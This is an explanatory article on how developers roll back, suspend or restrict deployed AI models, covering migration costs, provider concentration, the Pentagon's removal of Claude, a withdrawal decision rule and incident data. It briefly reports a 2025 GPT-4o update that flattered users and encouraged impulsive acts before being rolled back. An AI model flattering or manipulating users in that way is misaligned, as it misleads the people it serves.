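# Withdrawing a deployed AI model without wide disruption: rollback, suspension, staged release and fallback

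## What does it mean to roll back, suspend or restrict a deployed model?

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the company that built it can use, through an app, a website or their own software. Withdrawal is any step that takes all or part of such a model out of use. The developer may replace the model with an earlier version (a rollback), stop access to it for some or all users (a suspension), or switch off one function and leave the rest running (a capability removal).

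Most work on the dangers of AI models has looked at testing them before release. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) opened the discussion of what developers should do after release, a question on which they found very little public work. They expected problems after release because tests will miss some dangers, and because a model that was safe at launch can become more dangerous once users connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it.

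### The path of one request

Larkfield, a hypothetical chain of clinics, uses a single model for a support desk that answers patients' questions about bills and appointments, a coding tool for its programmers, and a triage line that takes down callers' symptoms and suggests how soon a nurse should ring back.

A patient types a question into the support desk's chat window. Larkfield's software adds a prompt, the standing instructions its staff wrote and tested, and sends the whole text to the developer's API (application programming interface), through which other companies' programs reach the model. The request specifies which model to use. The developer's servers route the request, check it with safety classifiers (filters for dangerous content) and run it through the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. This calculation gives a probability for each possible next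 piece of text, and a sampling step picks one. The process repeats until the answer is complete.

Larkfield may never deal with the developer. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the company that trains a model, the company that serves it and the person who uses it are often separate parties. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft resell access to models, sometimes under different names. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists the same model as `claude-opus-4-8` on the company's own API and `anthropic.claude-opus-4-8` on Amazon Bedrock. A second Amazon service uses Anthropic's names, according to AWS's *Available models*. To withdraw a model everywhere, someone has to stop it on each of these services.

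Some model names refer to a snapshot, a fixed version of the model. Others are aliases, which the developer can point at a new version at any time. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest snapshot of that version. Anthropic has left the date out of snapshot names since its 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but is a snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows the alias `chat-latest` moving to a new version three times between August and November 2026, each time with advice to use other models for production work.

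If Larkfield uses an alias, the developer can change the model behind it, and change it back, without Larkfield doing anything. If Larkfield uses a snapshot, the model stays the same until Larkfield requests another or the developer switches that snapshot off. A snapshot protects Larkfield from unwelcome updates, but if the snapshot is faulty, Larkfield stays on it even after the developer has moved the alias back to a good version. On Microsoft's cloud, customers can set each deployment to upgrade automatically when a new default version appears, to upgrade automatically when the current version retires, or not to upgrade automatically, in which case the deployment stops working at retirement. Microsoft also keeps the previous major version available until the retirement date, so customers can roll back themselves.

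A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't, because the developer can still change the router, the classifiers and the sampling. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna took in images, without changing either model's name, and told customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The fault can also be in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints about its coding tool in spring 2026 to three causes: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The API was unaffected. Going back to an older model would not have removed any of these causes, so anyone planning a withdrawal first needs to find out which layer has failed.

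### Three kinds of withdrawal

A well-known rollback involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 and made the model flatter people, feed their anger and encourage impulsive acts. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

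On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, while its other models kept running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the government had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, and that it could ensure compliance only by cutting off everyone.

Capability removal is narrower than withdrawing a whole model. In January 2026, after users had made xAI's chatbot Grok undress women and children in photographs, the company kept Grok available but blocked its account on the social network X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the block also covered paying subscribers.

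Developers also routinely retire old models. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. An emergency withdrawal differs from routine retirement because it comes without that notice. Holding a model back before launch differs from both because no one loses a model they already rely on. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported one such case, OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

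### Five classes of deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues sort the options more finely, by what the developer limits. Their list draws heavily on an earlier paper by Shevlane and colleagues. The last column of the table below applies the list to Larkfield.

| What the developer limits | Examples | Possible effect at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block certain people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list | Larkfield keeps access if it is on the list |
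| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, outputs, end users or applications | Patients queue at busy hours |
| Capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can handle at once, limit its freedom to act alone | The coding tool fails on long files |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools | The triage line stops and the other two continue |
| Everything (shutdown) | Take the model off the market, cut power to its servers, destroy it, bar its return until an independent review | All three products stop |

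Blocking a group of users suspends the model for that group. Limits on capabilities and tools are capability removals, while a frequency cap only slows use down. Rollback has no row of its own but comes up under shutdown, where O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may also have to pull earlier versions if it cannot tell whether rolling back would solve the problem.

They intend developers to combine these measures, and illustrate this with two invented scenarios. In one, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, and users build autonomous agents that run a destabilisation campaign against a small country. The company restores the old cap for several months for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. In the other, attackers use a leaked model to work out prompts that defeat a second company's filters, and its model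 begins giving out instructions for making an airborne form of rabies. This company also considers exempting its approved customers, but removes access for everyone because the attackers could break into the exempt accounts.

These measures depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Once it has published the weights for anyone to download, other people hold copies, and O'Brien and colleagues regard the restrictions as largely unenforceable.

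### The blast radius of the fault and of the remedy

Engineers use "blast radius" to mean which users, products and services a failure affects, and how badly. Withdrawing a model also has a blast radius, which may differ from that of the fault.

Suppose Larkfield's model starts to underrate chest pain in callers over seventy. The fault affects a small share of one product's callers, though it could kill some of them. If the developer suspends the model, the support desk and the coding tool, which both work properly, go down too, and the triage line stops serving all the callers it was handling correctly. A fault can also affect more people than the withdrawal does. If the coding tool begins to write a security hole into Larkfield's patient database, the fault exposes every patient, while switching the tool off inconveniences a few programmers.

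Both mismatches between fault and remedy have occurred. According to Anthropic, the demonstration behind the June 2026 directive found a few minor, already known software flaws, but the remedy removed a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic was a party to the dispute and the government's letter gave no details, so the severity of the fault remains uncertain. With Grok, the remedy was at first too narrow. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that xAI had limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app still offered it without a subscription.

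Rolling back, suspending or restricting a model causes wider disruption when more products depend on it. The disruption is smaller where a fallback (an older version, another model, ordinary software or people) can take over.

### Why a model is harder to revert than ordinary code

Programmers revert ordinary code all the time. On 9 July 2025 a faulty code change disrupted some of OpenAI's services. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), the whole episode, including the rollback, lasted under an hour. The GPT-4o rollback took about a day, which OpenAI attributes to keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems. The two incidents differ too much in size to compare well, and ordinary rollbacks fail too. In another case OpenAI reverted a faulty configuration, but an automated system applied it again and caused a second outage. A more telling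 difference is that the broken code revealed itself through error messages, while GPT-4o's flattering replies produced no errors and the users who tried the update before launch had liked it.

Checking the repair is also harder than with ordinary software, where an engineer can repeat the input that caused the failure and see whether it fails again. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer is weak evidence that the repair worked. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* calls for a watch period after each stage of a repair.

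Companies also tune their prompts to the model version they have, and Anthropic itself began adjusting Claude Code to Opus 4.7 some weeks before that model came out. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured what happens when the version changes and the prompt does not. They had successive models grade how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. With one prompt, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 38.7% on the other. With another prompt, which scores the passage against a list of questions, the same switch raised agreement on both datasets. A single version change could therefore worsen Larkfield's triage line and improve its support desk.

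Rolling back to an older model can cause more regressions than upgrading to a newer one. When Yu and colleagues moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, both Meta open-weight models, the regression rate (how often a right grade turned wrong) was 6.7%. In the opposite direction it was 21.8%. Much of that gap must come from Llama 3 being the weaker model, since nobody had tuned the prompt to Llama 3.1, but a customer would still notice the loss after a rollback.

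Changing versions can also affect qualities that customers care about but have not written into their prompts. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that a minor update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that is easy to skim. Larkfield would have to rerun its own tests, because it cannot reliably predict which answers will get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested candidate warning signs, including the model's confidence in its answer, on six benchmarks and found none that worked on all of them. A rollback within days returns customers to a version that their prompts still fit, but months later they may have rewritten all their prompts for the newer model.

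A rollback changes only the model's future answers. Microsoft warns that a faulty filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. By the time Larkfield restores its old model, the support desk may have cancelled appointments, programmers may have put flawed code into service, and the triage line may have told people with chest pain to wait until morning. Larkfield's staff would have to find those callers, which is possible only if the company kept records of what the model told each caller.

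## Why does a widely used model become costly to withdraw?

When a developer switches off a snapshot, every request that names it fails. Larkfield's programmers could type in another model's name within minutes, and for some software that would be enough. Usually, though, other things depend on the old model too. Staff have tuned prompts to it, other programs rely on its answers being in a certain format, agents have stored notes for it to read, nurses have stopped practising the work it took over, and some users have grown fond of it. All of this adds to the withdrawal cost, which is the total loss to the developer, users and businesses built on the model.

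Withdrawing a model tends to become more disruptive the longer it stays in service. O'Brien and colleagues point out that by the time a danger is discovered, many other companies may have built the model into their systems.

### Prompts and tests tuned to one version

Tursio, a company whose software turns plain-English questions into database queries, built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI then retired that model, and later its replacement. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4-32k had passed all of Tursio's tests, but when the company ran its old prompts on newer models, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview 97.3%. The newer models invented column names and left out sorting steps that the question only implied. GPT-4.5-preview also added remarks that Tursio's software could not parse.

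GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally than its predecessor, so prompts that relied on the model to infer an unstated rule stopped working. Tursio wrote the rules out in full, which brought the score on its own tests back to 100%. That score shows only that Tursio fixed the failures it knew about. The first migration took a couple of months. Later ones took a couple of weeks, helped by a set of 110 test questions drawn from customers' queries.

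An update that raises a model's average score can also introduce new failures. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each per model, changing only the model's name between runs. They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test ruled out chance. On an instruction-following benchmark, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score by 1.9 points but made 8.3% of the questions reliably worse. Moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the average by 3.9 points, with 13.3% of the questions becoming reliably worse and 6.7% reliably better. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random a thousand times, their method found no reliable changes, so the changes they measured are real differences between the models.

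Nearly all of that 3.9-point loss came from formatting. Under a looser scoring rule that allows small departures from the requested format, the score fell by 0.04 points. A person reading the answers might not notice the difference, but a program that expects an exact format would fail. Xu and Wu chose these benchmarks because the models were inconsistent on them, so easier everyday tasks would probably show fewer changes.

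Some of the lost answers are to surprisingly easy questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* cites a question about the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey.

Verint, which sells customer-service software, replaced its model much more easily. Its question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month and ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that the company is forced to change models about every twelve months. The main replacement, Qwen3-32B, needed some examples of correct formatting in the prompt, and then beat the old model by an estimated 9.8 percentage points on Verint's own test questions. Adapting the prompt for another candidate,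 by hand and with automatic tools, produced nothing clearly better than the original prompt.

The Verint result comes from a small internal test of 51 questions, backed by 200 public ones, and the model Verint replaced was old and weak enough for most candidates to beat. Tursio's output also has to run as a database query, where one wrong column name ruins the answer, while Verint's answers mostly go to human agents who can cope with a change of wording. Larkfield would probably find its support desk easier to move to another model than its coding tool.

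### Code, approvals and contracts

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), the largest measurement of repair times, searched the public code site GitHub for changes that moved software away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Of the changes for models already shut down, an estimated 82% were made after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days late. Among the late changes, 9% were made within a week of the shutdown and 55% within three months.

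These figures overstate the damage somewhat. Two coders read a sample of the late changes and classed 40% as repairs to software in use, 45% as planned changes with no breakage mentioned, and the rest as tidying up lists of models. Public code also includes hobby projects that nobody watches, though projects with many followers were no quicker than the others.

Longer notice made late changes much less common. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of the changes came late, compared with 13% after OpenAI's one-year notice for its Assistants API, a service for building agents. Across all the retirements with a known notice period, notice about 2.7 times as long cut the odds of a late change by roughly three quarters. Part of the difference may come from the Assistants API, since leaving it meant rewriting code, which encourages planning. An emergency withdrawal comes with no notice,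 so all repairs start after the model has gone.

The size of the repair depends on what people built. Kim's median figures are:

| Type of application | Files changed | Lines of code added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agents that use tools | 5 | 63 |
| Search over the customer's own documents | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuning means training a model further on the customer's own examples. The tuned version depends on the original model, so if the original is withdrawn, the customer has to train a new tuned version. Only 62 of the changes involved fine-tuning. In the smaller sample that coders checked by hand, the three heavier types of change needed between 224 and 411 added lines of code. Line counts exclude the time staff spend testing, and fewer than one in twenty changes included a mention of a test suite.

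Some software failed without anyone noticing. In about 8% of the genuine migrations, the program caught the error from the missing model and kept running, returning an apology, an empty result or a fixed answer. One app for identifying dog breeds told every user that their dog was a golden retriever. If Larkfield's triage line failed this way, it might keep giving every caller the same advice.

A large company also has to approve the replacement. Verint considered only models that had passed its internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost and were available in the regions it serves. It replaced one model with two because Qwen3-32B could not process files.

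Contracts add further costs. A customer may have committed to a minimum spend with one provider and promised its own clients a level of service that depends on that provider's model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write the right to restrict or withdraw a model into their contracts and agree fallback options with customers in advance. Such a clause settles who may act and who bears the loss, but it would not keep Larkfield's phones answered if the model were withdrawn.

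### Stored memory and lost skills

An agent that works on a task for weeks keeps notes about what it has done and what its user prefers. If those notes are stored in Larkfield's database as ordinary text, another model can read them, although it may give them different weight. If the provider stores them, Larkfield has to export them first. The Assistants API kept customers' conversations on OpenAI's servers, so leaving it could mean moving those records as well as rewriting code.

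Document search software usually stores each document as a list of numbers computed by an embedding model, and finds relevant documents by comparing these lists. Lists from different embedding models cannot be compared, so replacing the model means processing every document again. This work is automated and takes hours or days, depending on the size of the archive.

Skills take longer to recover than data. Larkfield's nurses used to decide how soon each caller needed attention, but after two years with the triage line some will be out of practice and the newest will never have done it. The best-known measurement of this effect concerns an image-recognition aid, not a language model. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared doctors' unaided work at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI. The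 share of examinations in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, and a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. It also did not follow the doctors long enough to show how quickly their skill returns. If an entire team has left, hiring and training replacements could take months.

### Attachment: the retirement of GPT-4o

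OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default in ChatGPT. The same day, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's model menu without warning. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, so the change affected people who used ChatGPT directly but not most business software.

Users protested on Reddit and X, many under the tag #keep4o. Some complained that GPT-5 had disrupted their work routines, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and by the middle of the following week it was in their menu again by default. Altman said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on in their work, and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI removed GPT-4o again.

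That notice came on 29 January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used their feedback to give newer models a warmer style and let people adjust it. Users protested again, but OpenAI kept to the date.

Most people's attachment had therefore faded or moved to newer models within six months. The 0.1% figure somewhat understates the attachment that remained, because free users could not go back to GPT-4o. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, even that share could be several hundred thousand people. They may not accept a replacement model as a substitute, even if it scores better on every test.

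OpenAI had already rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users. The warmth that people missed in August may have been partly a milder form of the same trait. If so, such a fault makes a model harder to withdraw, because the users it affects most are the ones who most want to keep it. OpenAI could undo the August removal within days because it still had GPT-4o running and considered it safe to offer, an option it would not have after withdrawing a dangerous model.

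### How concentrated is business use?

If many companies depend on the same provider, a single withdrawal can set off all these repairs at once. In November 2026, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in its report on business spending, *2026* (2026), that Anthropic received 55% of companies' spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Menlo, which is an investor in Anthropic, put the previous year's shares at 40%, 27% and 21%, so the three providers' combined share rose from 88% to 95%. Open-source models accounted for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending.

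Ramp, which handles payments for businesses, has an AI index that counts customers instead of dollars. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any that paid for an AI product during the month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Since 56.8% paid at least one AI company, at least 28.6% must have paid both, which is about half of the businesses that bought AI.

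Many companies already have an account with a second provider. Employees can therefore open a different chatbot on the day the first one stops, but the company still has to rewrite the prompts in its software before a second model can do the same job.

Evidence on how readily customers switch providers is mixed. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) concludes from Ramp's data that businesses move easily between labs according to performance and price, and Google's fall from 21% to 9% in Menlo's figures supports that. In Kim's study, however, only 8% of the software that had lost its model moved to another provider, and most moved to a newer model from the same provider. These findings could both hold if companies choose freely when they start a project but then keep finished software with the same provider. Staying is easy after a routine retirement because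 the provider offers a successor. If a fault or a government order made all of a provider's models unavailable at once, these customers would have to switch providers.

These market shares are for providers, each of which sells several models, so withdrawing one model would affect fewer customers than the figures suggest. A withdrawal could halt much of the work at the firms that spend the most on AI but only inconvenience a typical firm. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. Firms in that top group spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32.

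### Removing Claude from the US government

In 2026 the US Defense Department stopped using Claude after a dispute over terms of use. The department had to find and replace every use of the model, as any customer would after a withdrawal, though Anthropic had not withdrawn it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the appeals court's opinion to recount how the Defense Department came to order the removal of Anthropic's products. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded terms that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon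 as practical" and within 180 days, by 2 September.

On 27 February, President Trump had also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but that wider ban did not hold. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that the White House had been "slapped down" for attempting it. By June, civilian agencies were asking for access to Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

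Claude's most prominent role at the Pentagon was helping to sort and analyse intelligence in the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir. It was also used in less visible places, and the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems for Anthropic products and remove them all by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

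On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had switched months earlier. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. The removal took about seven months, even though the organisation had a large budget and an order from its leadership.

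One official and one contractor described the cost as small. Michael said that users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both had reasons to play down any loss, since Michael's department had ordered the removal and Palantir sells it Maven. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the government portal, which could not build agents or connect to an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about Claude itself.

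A California judge ruled in August that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The department had also acted under a second law, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that action by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, as Vincent reported on 21 October. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November. The department has by now moved its work to other models, so even if Anthropic wins, going back would mean a second migration.

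### Which dependence is avoidable?

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute. Several engineers also advised against relying on one model in LeadDev's *AI models can disappear overnight* (2026). Sara Landi Tortoli, an AI product strategist, recommends keeping tools, memory, permissions, prompts and tests outside the model, so that a company can plug in a different model at the last step. Some of the others had a product to promote. Manik Surtani of the Agentic AI Foundation suggested the foundation's own agent, and Robert Keus, who favours open-source models, runs a chat service built on them.

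Kim's data support part of this advice. The model's name was written directly into the program in 94% of the applications that had to change, and in a quarter of cases it appeared in three or more files. Keeping the name in one settings file takes very little effort and would have reduced most of these repairs to a one-line change. Automatically checking that name against the provider's list of retirement dates is also easy. Neither measure helps with prompts that work on only one model.

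A software layer that can send requests to several providers helped less than its advocates suggest. It kept the repair fairly small, but 70% of the applications that already had such a layer were still late. Experience did not help much either. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of the changes came after the shutdown in both the first retirement and later ones, although the later repairs came sooner. These projects evidently could have prepared but chose to spend their time on something else, which is reasonable if a few weeks without the feature does little harm but would be a poor choice for a triage line.

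Other kinds of dependence come from the same work that makes the model useful. Larkfield could write plain prompts that work tolerably on any model, but it would lose the accuracy its staff gained by tuning them. It could also avoid fine-tuning and accept worse answers. Testing a second model for every product would keep both models usable, but Larkfield would have to do much of the work twice. It might reasonably do that for triage but not for billing questions.

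Nurses' skills are the hardest to maintain, because the triage line saves money by taking calls away from them. Larkfield could keep its nurses in practice by having them handle one call in ten without the model, which would cost about a tenth of the saving.

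## Does that cost deter developers and regulators from acting?

A developer warned that its model is dangerous seldom knows at first whether the warning is true, but it knows that withdrawing the model would break customers' software and lose revenue. The greater these losses, the stronger the evidence people may demand before they accept a withdrawal, and the longer a dangerous model may stay in use. A simple decision rule shows why even someone who weighs the consequences carefully would hesitate.

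### A rule for when to withdraw

Let p be the probability that the warning is true, H the harm that continued use would cause if it is, and C the cost of withdrawal. Keeping the model in service has an expected cost of p × H, because the harm occurs only if the warning is true. Withdrawing the model costs C whether or not the warning is true and, in the simplest case, prevents all the harm. Withdrawal therefore has the lower expected cost when p × H > C, or p > C/H.

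Suppose a customer reports that a widely used model is writing security holes into software. If the report is true, each further day of use will do $100 million of damage. Each day without the model costs its users and developer $20 million in lost work and revenue. The developer should withdraw the model once it thinks the report is more than 20% likely to be true. If a fallback can do most of the model's work, so that a day without the model costs only $4 million, the threshold drops to 4%. An engineer who puts the chance at 10% should therefore withdraw the model only if the fallback is available.

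The developer will usually want to investigate, and it can do so with the model running or stopped. If the warning has a 10% chance of being true, leaving the model running adds $10 million of expected harm per day, or $30 million over a three-day investigation. Stopping the model for those three days costs $60 million without a fallback and $12 million with one. If the warning turns out to be true, three days of continued use will have done $300 million of damage.

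Some withdrawal costs don't depend on how long the model is away. Once Larkfield's programmers have rewritten their prompts for another model, that money is gone even if the first model returns the next morning. Suppose the whole of C is a one-off cost of this kind. Waiting T days for a definite answer, and withdrawing only if the warning proves true, costs pHT + pC on average, while withdrawing at once costs C. Waiting is cheaper as long as

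T < (1 − p)C / (pH).

With p at 10%, that is 1.8 days if withdrawal costs $20 million and about nine hours if it costs $4 million. A higher withdrawal cost can therefore justify a longer wait, during which the harm grows if the warning is true.

### Where the rule is too simple

Withdrawal may remove only part of the harm. If half the users move to another model with the same flaw, withdrawing the first prevents $50 million of damage a day instead of $100 million, so the probability required to justify withdrawal doubles.

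H is also hard to estimate. An average of $100 million a day could come from a 95% chance of $5 million and a 5% chance of $1.9 billion. Nearly all of that average comes from the unlikely case, which nobody can measure well. Two careful engineers could therefore disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

False alarms do harm that the rule leaves out. A developer that acts on warnings with a 4% chance of being true will be wrong 24 times in 25. Each withdrawal may be worthwhile on its own, but customers will tire of repeated withdrawals and go elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms also lead staff to ignore alerts. They suggest a low threshold for gentle measures such as filtering outputs and a high one for shutdown. The rule supports the same approach, since a filter costs less than a shutdown.

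Whoever decides whether to withdraw a model seldom bears all the costs. Suppose the developer would bear $12 million of the $20 million withdrawal cost, but expects to pay only $20 million of the $100 million of harm, through lawsuits and lost business. Its threshold for withdrawing the model is 60%, three times the 20% threshold for everyone taken together. A fallback lowers the developer's threshold only if it reduces the developer's own loss. Falling back to an earlier version of the same model does that, because customers stay. Moving customers to a rival's model protects them, but the developer may lose their business permanently.

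Regulators don't lose revenue when they stop a model, but everyone who loses service will blame them if they stop it in error, and few people will notice if they prevent a harm.

### What a developer stands to lose

O'Brien and colleagues expect several pressures to discourage developers from withdrawing a model. A withdrawal that breaks customers' products damages the developer's reputation. The developer also loses income while the model is down, and customers who switch to a competitor in the meantime may not return. Its contracts may guarantee a minimum uptime, and the developer might then feel pressed to restore a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that these contracts include exceptions for emergencies. They fear that the pressures will lead developers to build poor tools for withdrawal or set too high a bar for using them.

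Competition makes the problem worse. The cautious developer pays for the withdrawal and loses customers to less cautious rivals. If those rivals offer a model with the same danger, the withdrawal also prevents less harm. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a company that pauses development alone could lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. Withdrawing one model is usually a smaller sacrifice than pausing development, because the developer can keep selling its other models and building new ones.

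O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could share the loss through a mutual insurance pool, as shipowners do. The pool would cover part of a member's losses when it has to pull a model, and would need rules against free riders. Governments could also penalise developers that withdraw a dangerous model too slowly, which would raise their share of H.

In 2016, Microsoft pulled Tay, a chatbot that had begun producing racist posts, after 16 hours. In 2022, Meta pulled Galactica, a language model for scientific writing that made up facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that little depended on either model by then, and worry that companies will be less willing to pull models that many other products rely on. Two cases are too few to establish that, and both models were free experiments that had publicly embarrassed their makers, so the companies had little reason to keep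 them up anyway.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) analysed 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently read the entries and recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where the models disagreed, Perez applied a procedure fixed in advance and decided some of the hard cases personally.

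Excluding the 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm leaves 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these (80%). Of the other 241, companies or other private organisations decided to stop the system in 76, government agencies in 58 and courts in 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut the system off in 34, and an automatic technical cut-off stopped it in 32.

In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, Perez judged that someone had the means to stop the system and did not use them. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but some necessary element was missing. Usually that was legal or institutional authority, though the pattern was different for physical harm:

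| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is an example of missing authority. American courts kept using it for years after researchers had documented racial bias, and no institution was responsible for reviewing or withdrawing it. In 30 of 35 cases involving agentic systems, which carry out several steps with little supervision, the technical means were missing. They were also missing in 18 cases of physical harm involving chatbots and similar systems, mostly self-harm or harm from medical advice.

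The division between legal and technical gaps is less certain than the overall count. The two language models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. The coding rules also automatically class harms from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases.

These data do not show whether cost was the reason for inaction. Perez recorded the type of harm and how autonomous the system was, but not how many people used it or what stopping it would have cost. Many of the harms were also over before anyone could react, as when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in 2016. The coding rules do not count a later withdrawal as a stop, so when a shopping mall took its security robots off patrol within days of one hitting a small child, the incident still counted as unstopped.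 The database may also omit harms that someone quietly averted.

Cost is an obvious possible reason for the 340 unused stops, but some operators may instead have disputed the problem or not known about it. Cost could also explain some of the cases of missing authority. Where no one had the power to make a company switch off its system, the company may have been able to do so itself but kept it running because stopping would have been expensive.

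### What delays product recalls

Studies of recalls come closer to testing the effect of cost, because researchers can compare how long companies waited with what they stood to lose. *Before It's Too Late* models a profit-maximising manufacturer that notices a possible defect and checks the predictions against car industry data. A firm considers delaying a recall when it notices the defect early, when publicity about the recall would hurt sales more, and when its profit margin is high relative to the cost of the recall.

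The effect of the margin means that a recall that is cheap relative to profits can still come late. The firm is probably protecting future sales, which are worth more to it than the repair would cost. An AI developer might likewise delay a rollback that takes only minutes if announcing the fault would drive customers away.

The same model predicts that a firm inclined to delay will also investigate less, and even less when the defect seems likely to require a recall. The decision rule treats p as given, but a firm that fears an expensive recall can keep p low by not investigating.

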